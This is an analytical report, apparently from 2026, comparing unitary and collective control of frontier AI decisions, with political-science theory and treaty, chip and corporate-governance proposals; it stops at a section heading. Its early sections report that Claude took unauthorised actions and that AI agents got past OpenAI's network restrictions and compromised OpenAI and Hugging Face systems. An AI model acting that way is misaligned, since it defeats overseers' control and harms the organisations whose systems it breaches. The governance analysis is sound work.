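# Shared or Single Control of Frontier AI: The Evidence from Political Science

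## The decisions at stake and the ways of sharing them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies and projects that build them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Somebody has to decide when to train a more powerful model, whether to release it and when to halt. One view is that a single accountable person or body should hold those powers, and another is that several people or bodies should have to agree. A mixed position is that starting something risky should require wide agreement and stopping it should require little. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have compared single and shared control for decades in governments, company boards, committees and armed forces, but hardly ever in AI companies.

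The question became pressing in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

### From the first training run to the weights

A go decision starts or continues something risky, and a stop decision halts, delays or withdraws it. The earliest go decision in a model's life is whether to start a large training run. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off one such run in November 2026. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of its next model would not begin before January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted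 the delay.

Once a run is under way, someone may have to decide whether it should continue after a warning sign. Anthropic paused some training when its model Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). That summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Part of the reason was an incident between May and July in which AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, got past OpenAI's network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues,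 engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. Work in progress continues unless somebody intervenes, so people can make this kind of go decision without noticing it.

Developers also decide how to use a new model inside the company. They can have it write code or run experiments, including experiments towards its successor, before anyone outside has seen it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix a released model, and that nothing comparable exists for internal use. Lotz reported that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with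 internet access, then examined each workload before letting it resume.

Release is the decision that outsiders notice most. Developers choose not only whether to release a model but also how and under what conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). For instance, they can release it gradually, or offer only hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers. People who disagree about a release can therefore often bargain over its terms. However, release comes late in a model's development, after the decisions about training. OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk gave a role to a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, but the arrangement covered only deployment and left out the earlier training decisions (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, *AI Governance at the Frontier*, 2025).

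When a company withdraws a model after release, or a government forces it to, someone has to decide whether to bring the model back. The US Commerce Department reviewed national security concerns about two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before the government lifted its export limits on them on 30 June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, tied the reactivation to the department's permission, which means Anthropic could not have decided alone to bring the models back.

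The last decision is whether to share the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible step like this is real only if someone can prevent it.

### Three officials and one release

Under unitary control, one person or one tightly led body can make a decision without anyone else's agreement. Under collective control, the decision needs the agreement of several people or bodies who can disagree. Suppose three officials, A, B and C, have to decide whether to release a model that may be dangerous. If A alone holds the power, control is unitary, and B and C can only advise. If the three share it, the outcome depends on the decision rule, which is the number *k* of the *n* decision-makers who must agree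 before an action goes ahead.

| Rule for release | Refusals that block it | A and B say yes, C says no | Only A says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree (3 of 3) | 1 | No release | No release |
| Two must agree (2 of 3) | 2 | Release | No release |
| Any one may release (1 of 3) | 3 | Release | Release |

If *k* of *n* people must agree to act, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block the action. The top and bottom rows of the table could both be called "shared control," since three officials have a say in each, but the outcome depends on the most cautious official when "all must agree" and on the most eager when "any one may release." Rocket launches follow the "all must agree" rule. The launch team asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

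The bottom row also differs from unitary control. Letting any of three officials release a model is more permissive than naming one of them to decide, because the model is released if even one of the three is in favour. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock drew this distinction in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Similarly, if a town let any resident order street repairs at everyone's expense, it would repair far too much, because each resident would get the full benefit of a smooth street and pay only a small share of the bill. A single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less.

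Buchanan and Tullock argued that a person choosing a decision rule has to trade off external costs against decision costs. External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that go against them. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, since nobody willingly consents to an uncompensated loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise as more people must agree, especially steeply near unanimity, where each person can hold out for the whole gain. If only decision costs mattered, the two economists wrote in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs, and it varies with the activity. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want something close to unanimity for changes to property rights. The claim about unanimity carries over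 badly to AI, because external costs vanish only for people who have a vote. If A, B and C all profit from a release while the public bears the risk, requiring all three to agree does not protect the public.

Under "all must agree", each official is a veto player. The term comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose *Veto Players* (2002) defines it as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. The US president, House and Senate are veto players under the constitution, and the parties in a European coalition are veto players because the government depends on them. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) equates having a veto with deciding under a unanimity rule. A committee with its own internal decision rule can count as one veto player.

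An official is pivotal in a particular decision when their choice changes the outcome, given what the others choose. When all three officials must agree, C is pivotal only if A and B have both said yes. Under a two-of-three rule, C is pivotal when A and B split, and under an "any one may release" rule, only when both have refused.

The effect of each rule depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the decision-makers fail to agree. The table assumes that the model stays unreleased. If the model is already on sale and the three officials must all agree to withdraw it, the same rule lets any one of them keep a dangerous model on the market. Tsebelis concedes in a footnote that "default outcome" would be a more accurate term than his "status quo", though in parliaments the two usually coincide. AI companies can set the default deliberately. At OpenAI, the default is to pause an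 activity when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Two more terms concern whether additional decision-makers provide additional checks. Correlated error is the tendency of decision-makers to be wrong together because they share information, incentives or a source. If A, B and C all rely on the same test report and the testers missed the danger, the second and third signatures provide no extra protection. A multi-key arrangement is a technical or procedural lock that opens only when a set number of separate key-holders act. It can stop A from releasing the model alone, but it does not ensure that A, B and C judge the risks independently.

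### How many people, how many organisations, how many companies

In arguments about "centralised" and "decentralised" AI, the number of people who must agree is often confused with the number of organisations or states they come from. Three people whose agreement is required might all work for one company and owe their jobs to the same chief executive, or they might come from a company, a regulator and a foreign government. The decision rule could be identical in both cases, but the chance that someone refuses would be very different.

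Even a mixed membership guarantees little, because adding a member changes no outcome if that member's preferences always lie among those of the existing veto players. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule, and because of it he warns that just counting veto players can mislead.

The remaining question is how centralised the industry is. A single global AI project could be run by a committee whose members all hold vetoes, and a dozen rival companies could each be run by one person. In the second case, each release decision is under single control, but the world as a whole has something close to an "any one may release" rule, because a dangerous model from any of the twelve is enough to do harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow its own pace but not that of its rivals. Sharing control within one company does not solve that problem.

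### Who actually decides in governments

Foreign policy researchers faced a similar sorting problem, since constitutions are a poor guide to who makes a government's decisions. In *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, Hermann and Hermann (1989) proposed looking for the "ultimate decision unit", meaning whoever can commit the government's resources on an issue and make a choice that others in the government can't easily reverse. They distinguished three types of unit.

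A predominant leader can make the choice alone and stifle opposition. Abraham Lincoln is said to have told his cabinet that "the vote is eleven to one and the one has it". A single group, such as the Soviet Politburo, decides together, face to face. The third type, which later researchers call a coalition, consists of separate actors, none of whom can act for the government alone and who have no common body above them. *Foreign Policy by Coalition* (Hagan, Everts and colleagues, 2001) explains that a member can block the others by casting a veto, threatening to bring down the government, or withholding money or troops, and usually has to consult a party or faction before agreeing to anything. The coalitions it describes worked under very different rules. The Dutch cabinet required unanimity in handling NATO cruise missiles in the 1980s, Japanese officials under pressure over the yen in 1971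 decided by majority, and revolutionary Iran had no settled rule during the hostage crisis that began in 1979.

A predominant leader is a clear case of unitary control and a coalition a clear case of collective control. A single group can be either, depending on whether its members can refuse its leader. Historians still disagree about the British inner cabinet in the Munich crisis of 1938. Some treat Neville Chamberlain as a predominant leader who used his colleagues for cover, but Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues note in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (2001) that the cabinet overruled him in the last two of the five decisions at the height of the crisis. They test whether a participant can block or reverse the decision. The same test applies to a safety committee at an AI company. If the chief executive can release a model over the committee's objection, control is unitary,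 even if the organisation chart shows it as shared.

The unit that decides can also change with the issue. Hermann and Hermann point out that an American president may commit the country alone with an answer at a press conference, while a treaty needs the Senate's consent. We have no reason to expect AI companies to be more uniform. The person who can pause a training run at night, for example, may have no say over a release.

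### What counts as a good decision, and what counts as evidence

A good safety decision avoids both approving something dangerous and stopping something needlessly. If only dangerous approvals counted as errors, a body that never approved anything would look perfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients, and they add that the number of stops does not measure control. Needless stops can also harm safety. When OpenAI moved its paused work into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), which suggests that the pause had delayed some of that research too.

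The outcome of a single decision is a poor guide to its quality, because a reckless release may turn out harmless and a careful one may go wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore review the decision itself, asking whether the people responsible disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. This is a fair way to judge one decision, but it cannot establish whether committees or single leaders make fewer mistakes. That would take many decisions with known results, which AI has not yet produced, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. It is mostly of three kinds.

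Cross-country statistics compare dozens of governments at once. Their main weakness is that institutions are not randomly assigned. Countries with coalition governments also differ from others in history, wealth and party system, and any of these may explain a difference in results. Measurement is also difficult. Hermann and Hermann covered 25 nations from 1959 to 1968 but often could not learn who had made a given decision, so they asked country specialists about each regime and its policy groups and inferred the probable decision unit from the answers. Tsebelis describes his own data as very reliable for some chapters and less so for others.

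In laboratory experiments, researchers can randomly assign people to decide alone or together on tasks with a known right answer, so they can be far more confident about cause and effect. But the experiments are less realistic, because the participants are often students, the stakes are small, and nobody's career or company depends on the result.

Case histories come closest to showing how real decisions are made, but the selection of cases is often doubtful. Beasley and colleagues gathered 65 from 31 countries and acknowledged that the set was not a representative sample. Advanced graduate students wrote 77 percent of the studies, mostly from secondary sources. The outcome implied by the decision-unit framework matched the historical one in 54 of the 65 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the outcomes were already on record when the analysts did their work. The students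 were also more confident in their judgements about predominant leaders (80 percent with high confidence, on average) than about single groups (70 percent) or coalitions (67 percent), partly because one leader's decisions are easier to document than an argument among several people. It is also unclear what should count as one case. Beasley and colleagues counted fifteen separate occasions for decision in the United States' effort to get an aircrew and their plane back from China in the spring of 2001, which most historians would treat as a single case.

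## The case for shared control

Supporters of shared control worry more about abuse than about honest mistakes. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, could give whoever commands it more power than any government or company has ever had. Supporters therefore conclude that no single person, company or state should command it. They also argue that partners who fear one another will insist on checks, and that a veto protects whoever holds it. Some have turned these arguments into draft treaties and technical designs detailed enough to work out who could block which actions.

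### Why one controller would be dangerous

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that both needed checks on their power. He fears that someone could use AI to seize power. Seizing power today requires many people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. In Amodei's example, a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject.

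Requiring several people to approve the use of such a system would restore some of those refusals. If six of nine people must approve, plotters have to win over six people instead of a single controller, and anyone they approach may refuse or warn the others. Amodei suggests that a legal review panel or the courts could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. However, extra approvers would not stop a leader who can appoint and dismiss them all, or a plotter with a copy of the system that needs nobody's approval. Amodei also warns that a seizure of power could happen very quickly or in secret, so the approvers might learn of it too late.

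The same argument applies between countries. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a coalition of democracies build the technology together so that no single country controls superintelligence. Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition to stay democratic. First, each member will fear losing power to the others and will demand checks before joining. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random. If one leader in ten wanted to be a dictator and nine countries had one vote each, the chance that a majority of the leaders wanted to would be below one in a thousand.

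That calculation assumes the leaders' ambitions are unrelated, which may be wrong if the same political movement wins elections in several countries. It also assumes equal votes, but in Forethought's own plan the United States has more than half the votes, so it is always the median voter on ordinary decisions.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as an alternative to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for war or science.

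The plan has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries and companies could buy in later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to train the models and would pay for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen.

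Forethought considers the monopoly as important as the voting. A single project with no close rival could slow down at dangerous moments, and Forethought thinks even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. The monopoly would also put all frontier development under one set of rules, so it matters a great deal who can block a decision.

### Who can block a major decision

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves would share 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions on its own. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the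 agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The United States could therefore block any major decision alone, since everyone else would have at most 48 percent. A two-thirds vote of the nine founders requires six, so any four could also block a decision, however few shares they owned. For example, New Zealand, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands could together stop a release that the United States and the other four founders wanted.

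The two-thirds vote could be an even tighter limit. If every share carried a vote and no country outside the founding group supported the United States, the nine founders would have 67 percent of the vote between them, barely above two-thirds. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, any one of them could block the decision.

Companies and individuals can buy from the 23 percent of shares on sale, but only countries can vote, so the American share of the vote grows as private buyers hold more equity. The figures below assume that countries hold and vote all the other shares.

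| Equity held by companies and individuals | US share of votes | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| 11.5% | 58.8% | 7.9 points |
| 23% | 67.5% | None |

Once private buyers held 22 percent, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the founders' rule would restrain it. Forethought's description of the plan includes that rule, but the draft treaty in its appendix leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the treaty as drafted, the United States could then deploy a model, release its weights or even amend the treaty without any other country's consent. The omission is probably a mistake, because Forethought presents the rule as a meaningful constraint on American power.

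The list of major decisions also omits starting a training run, halting one, and withdrawing a model already in use. Members would have to agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might cover these cases. If it did not, the United States could start or stop a run alone. Its partners could delay a release, but they could not vote to end a run that frightened them.

### Split weights and kill switches

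Voting rules would not restrain an American government willing to break them. Half of the project's computing power would be on US territory, and Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI existed. Forethought's proposal therefore adds two physical safeguards.

The first is a multi-key arrangement for the weights. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and give each founder part of the key, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same plan, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method. The project could treat the key as a number and, using arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key. Each founder would receive one point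 on the polynomial. Any six points determine the polynomial and reveal the key, but with only five, every possible key remains equally likely.

The founders would have equal power over this lock, unlike in the votes. The United States would need five partners to open it. Six of its allies could open the lock on their own, even though they could never outvote the United States. However, the lock would protect only stored weights. Running a model requires decrypting it, so a government that seized a data centre where the model was already running might not need anyone else's part.

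Forethought proposes installing kill switches in the data centres in case the United States seizes them, and giving the leaders of all founding members access. It does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone, and the draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the split weights. If all nine founders had to act together, the United States could block the shutdown of data centres it had just seized. Requiring only six of the nine would prevent this, but six governments would have to agree during a crisis. If any founder could act alone, New Zealand could shut down the world's only frontier project, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute.

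Forethought concedes that the United States could plausibly refuse the switches. Its footnotes include a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own share at any time if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. In this version, one founder clearly can act alone. It could do less damage by mistake or through blackmail, but it would also have less power to stop a cheating partner, whose chips would survive.

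Forethought has serious doubts about the whole plan. An international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, which could cause it to fall behind competitors or make incompetent decisions that end in AI taking over. Involving more governments would also make secrets harder to keep. And an international project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Even though Forethought supports shared control, it wants to limit the number of governments that can block decisions. It prefers its coalition to a project led by the United Nations partly because the coalition would be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes.

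They also admit that the choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. People in India or Brazil, for example, would not have the protection of a veto under this plan. Forethought has since become more hesitant because it now thinks that AI may speed up its own development less dramatically and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

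### A treaty with an American and a Chinese veto

In Forethought's plan, countries share control in order to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes shared control to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people will control it.

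Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a measure of the total computation used in training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many. Forethought's treaty would require permission for runs above 10²⁷ operations, a threshold a thousand times higher. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could go ahead under the draft treaty only if an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, approved them in writing. Either inspector could refuse or require changes.

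An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A separate technical body would track chips and monitor training day to day, but any Council member could veto its decisions. Because neither country would rely on the other's word, each would do its own checking and could use its veto to reject what it did not believe.

The default is mostly cautious, because training above the threshold is already illegal and either government can keep it illegal by refusing an exemption. If the technical body proposed an exemption for a large medical model, for example, China could block it. The technical body could also order a pause without both governments' agreement when monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

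In two situations, though, the veto could weaken safety. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either government could therefore restore the looser limits by refusing approval. The draft also makes no exception for pause orders, so read literally, it would let a government cancel an order to pause its own training run. The ban on the largest runs would reduce this danger.

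Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. They expect that other powerful states may join. Everyone else could attend discussions by invitation but not vote. They also list drawbacks of their proposal, including lost benefits from AI, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and new openings for authoritarian abuse. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty is missing. Malo Bourgon told Canadian MPs the same, according to the record on openparliament.ca, and urged governments to build the technical and legal ability to impose such limits in case they later want to.

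### Chips that need several signatures

A treaty depends on governments obeying it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would enforce the rules themselves. Each AI chip would have a second, tamper-resistant processor that controls what the chip may do. To change the rules, every approver (probably a major state or group of states) would have to sign an update with a secret digital key. The manufacturer would store the matching public keys in the processor, which would reject any update without all the signatures.

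Governments that distrust one another might not trust the processor either. One remedy is for each of two rival blocs to build one. All data would have to pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the chip as long as it did not expect the blocs to collude.

In the basic version, every set of rules expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip locks unless its owner installs a new one. All approvers must sign new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones, so that no single approver can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. That power would be especially dangerous if a country had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's and keep running its own.

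Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity for new rules because it makes abuse difficult. If a supermajority could change the rules, a group of states might slow down the type of chip one rival used, or force the leading AI country to share its technology. Any major state would therefore bargain for enough votes to block changes on its own.

However, requiring unanimity has a serious drawback. Because the approvers decide on new restrictions rather than on a release, the one most willing to take risks can keep the old rules in place, even if evidence of a new danger has convinced all the others. Each additional approver makes such a veto more likely and slows agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider this delay a problem because AI develops so fast.

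One response is to defend the universal veto, an argument Aarne and Petrie present without fully endorsing. AI development could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival, so it may be reasonable to require the consent of all major stakeholders. Under this design, the majority would lose its power to extend old rules. When the rules expired, every approver would have to agree before work could continue, and control would pass from the least cautious approver to the most cautious.

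The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for AI research. Chips that run existing models in hospitals or power grids could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, so a disagreement would halt research on stronger models without switching off the current ones. But Aarne and Petrie expect those basic rules to be very hard to build into early versions, and they expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. The value of requiring several signatures also depends on the judgement of each signatory, and older multi-key systems offer some evidence on this.

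### A veto from outside the company

Treaties and new chips would take years. A simpler way to share control is to let someone outside the company block a release. Amodei wants the US government to have this power, as the Federal Aviation Administration can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. Qualified third parties would test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

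Under this proposal, either the company or the government could stop a release. Amodei would confine the government's veto to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, since he doesn't fully trust governments either. He also wants AI companies to separate powers internally more than ordinary firms do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But the government's veto would apply only to deployment, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

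Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the CEO's ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The same month, the government used such a power against Anthropic by ordering it to restrict access to its model Fable. The administration had never before given an AI company such an order, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

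The government lifted those limits at the end of June, but in August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was still regularly blocking frontier releases on unspecified criteria, while Congress was weighing various bills. In practice, the United States therefore already has an outside veto holder, but without the published tests and safeguards that Amodei asked for. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who should make the decision or what evidence should trigger it, and concluded that neither companies nor governments were likely to accept the other's sole authority.

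Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. That authority can fine or expel brokers and answers to a federal agency. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the AI companies intended to start theirs without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

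This was not the companies' first choice. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia objected publicly, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body's planned tasks include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors, but not the power to block a release. The companies had not decided whether it should test models itself.

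As planned, the body would not be a veto player. Even if it gained a veto, its three founders would share a commercial interest in releasing models, so the agreement of all three would protect outsiders less than it might seem to. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to competitors. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

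## The case for one accountable decision-maker

Supporters of unitary control expect members of a group to decide slowly, quarrel and then blame one another for the result. Alexander Hamilton made the best-known version of this argument in *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, when the states were debating whether to ratify the US Constitution. Today's versions concern company founders and government AI projects, but most of their reasoning is already in Hamilton's essay.

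### Speed and blame

Hamilton opposed proposals to make a president get the agreement of an executive council of six to twelve members. His first objection was that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group, and that these qualities decline as the group grows. He argued that people often oppose a plan only because they had no part in making it. Consulting them can backfire, because someone who has advised against a plan may want it to fail out of pride. Even if no council members plotted together, Hamilton expected their differences of opinion to make the council habitually slow and feeble.

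His second objection was that shared power hides faults. When a decision goes wrong, each member can claim that the others overruled him, and outsiders can't tell whether he is lying. New York's governor and a council shared the power to appoint officials. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. When blame is unclear, officials worry less about public opinion, and the public doesn't know whom to remove or punish.

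These two arguments can conflict. Secrecy helps one person act quickly, but it also hides what that person did. A chief executive who overrules the safety team in a confidential meeting acts quickly but is hardly accountable. There are also ways to make clear who is to blame without giving one person control. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends naming anyone who overrides a safety pause, and stating their reasons, before the release goes ahead. A committee could do the same by recording each member's vote.

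Hamilton also denied that a small council was safer than one person. He argued that a clever leader could draw a dozen people into a plot, that together they would have more influence than any of them alone, and that a single ruler attracts more suspicion. In his view, a group is safer only when it is too large to collude. The nine governments in Forethought's plan would be few enough to collude by this standard, though rival governments have more reason to watch one another than councillors in one capital do. Automated armies would also weaken his argument, because a single plotter would no longer need influential partners.

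Hamilton admitted that history offered little guidance. Rome's two consuls held equal power and often quarrelled, but he was surprised that they had not quarrelled more. He thought this was because they shared a class interest and customarily divided the work, with one governing the city and the other commanding in the provinces. If he was right, shared control ran smoothly in Rome when the consuls did little to check each other.

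### One executive, many legislators

Hamilton favoured a single decision-maker only for the executive. He wanted a numerous legislature, because in lawmaking "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". Disagreement may obstruct good laws, but it also encourages deliberation and restrains the majority. Once a law passes, the opposition has to stop, but a divided executive can keep quarrelling over every step of carrying it out.

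By these tests, releasing a new model is more like passing a law. The company usually chooses the date and has time for some weeks of argument, and the decision affects millions of people who took no part in it. Publishing the weights is an even clearer case, since nobody can recall them. Responding to a model that is breaking out of its network is more like fighting a war, so the argument for speed applies in full. Hamilton's essay therefore supports putting one person in charge of operations better than it supports putting one person in charge of releases. His argument about blame applies to both, because board members can also use a collective vote to avoid blame for a release.

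### The founder who can refuse shareholders

The usual argument for unitary control of a company is that shareholders would otherwise push the founder to put profit first. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought it was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had distrusted him as the owner of a public forum. Some companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, partly to avoid this problem. A founder with most of the votes can block such a sale more simply, by voting it down.

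However, selling a company is an unusual decision. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that American law gives ordinary boards considerable latitude to consider things other than immediate profit, so directors can usually delay a product legally. But shareholders who wanted the revenue may remove them for it, and founder control mainly protects against such removal.

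Anthropic defended founder control when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, although an independent trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the company's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors have little way to verify this claim about the character of seven people.

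A less personal argument is that the founders own little of the company, so they would bear only a small share of the cost of refusing a profitable release. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that such shares let founders keep control with small stakes. Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that each founder owns about 1.4 percent. If a delay cost the company $10 billion, each would lose about $140 million, and other owners would bear roughly nine-tenths of the total. Small stakes also make it cheaper for the founders to gamble with other people's money, and 1.4 percent is still worth about $21 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

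Lichtenberg also cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control need not be bad for investors, but the figures don't measure safety. The companies able to impose such terms may also be the ones that investors most wanted to buy.

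Voting control also does not provide the money to cover a delay. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs should model a 90-day delay before a launch to see whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion in computing costs. It will probably need rapidly growing revenue or more money from investors, who can refuse to provide it however few votes they have.

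### An owner who wants to live

Some supporters of unitary control rely on the decision-maker's self-preservation rather than good character. Someone like Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, presumably does not want to die. If he came to believe a project might kill everyone, he could stop it that day. In a large bureaucracy, every manager might share that fear, but none might have the power to stop the project.

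Critics reply that single owners vary more than committees do. Suppose a committee would leave a project with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and a single owner is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. If the cautious owner would cut the risk to 10 percent and the reckless one would raise it to 30, the average risk is still 20 percent. But recklessness may do more harm than caution does good, because one company can advance the frontier by itself but cannot make the rest of the industry pause. If the cautious owner could cut the risk only to 15 percent and the reckless one would raise it to 50, the average would be 32.5 percent.

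The answer changes if disaster is likely anyway. If the risk starts at 90 percent, a cautious owner might cut it to 40 percent, while a reckless one could add at most ten points, so the average would be no higher than 70 percent. People who think the present course is probably fatal therefore have a reason to prefer single owners, while those who think it is fairly safe have a reason to prefer committees. This reasoning assumes that cautious and reckless owners are equally common, but the people who end up owning AI companies may be unusually fond of risk.

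### A government chain of command

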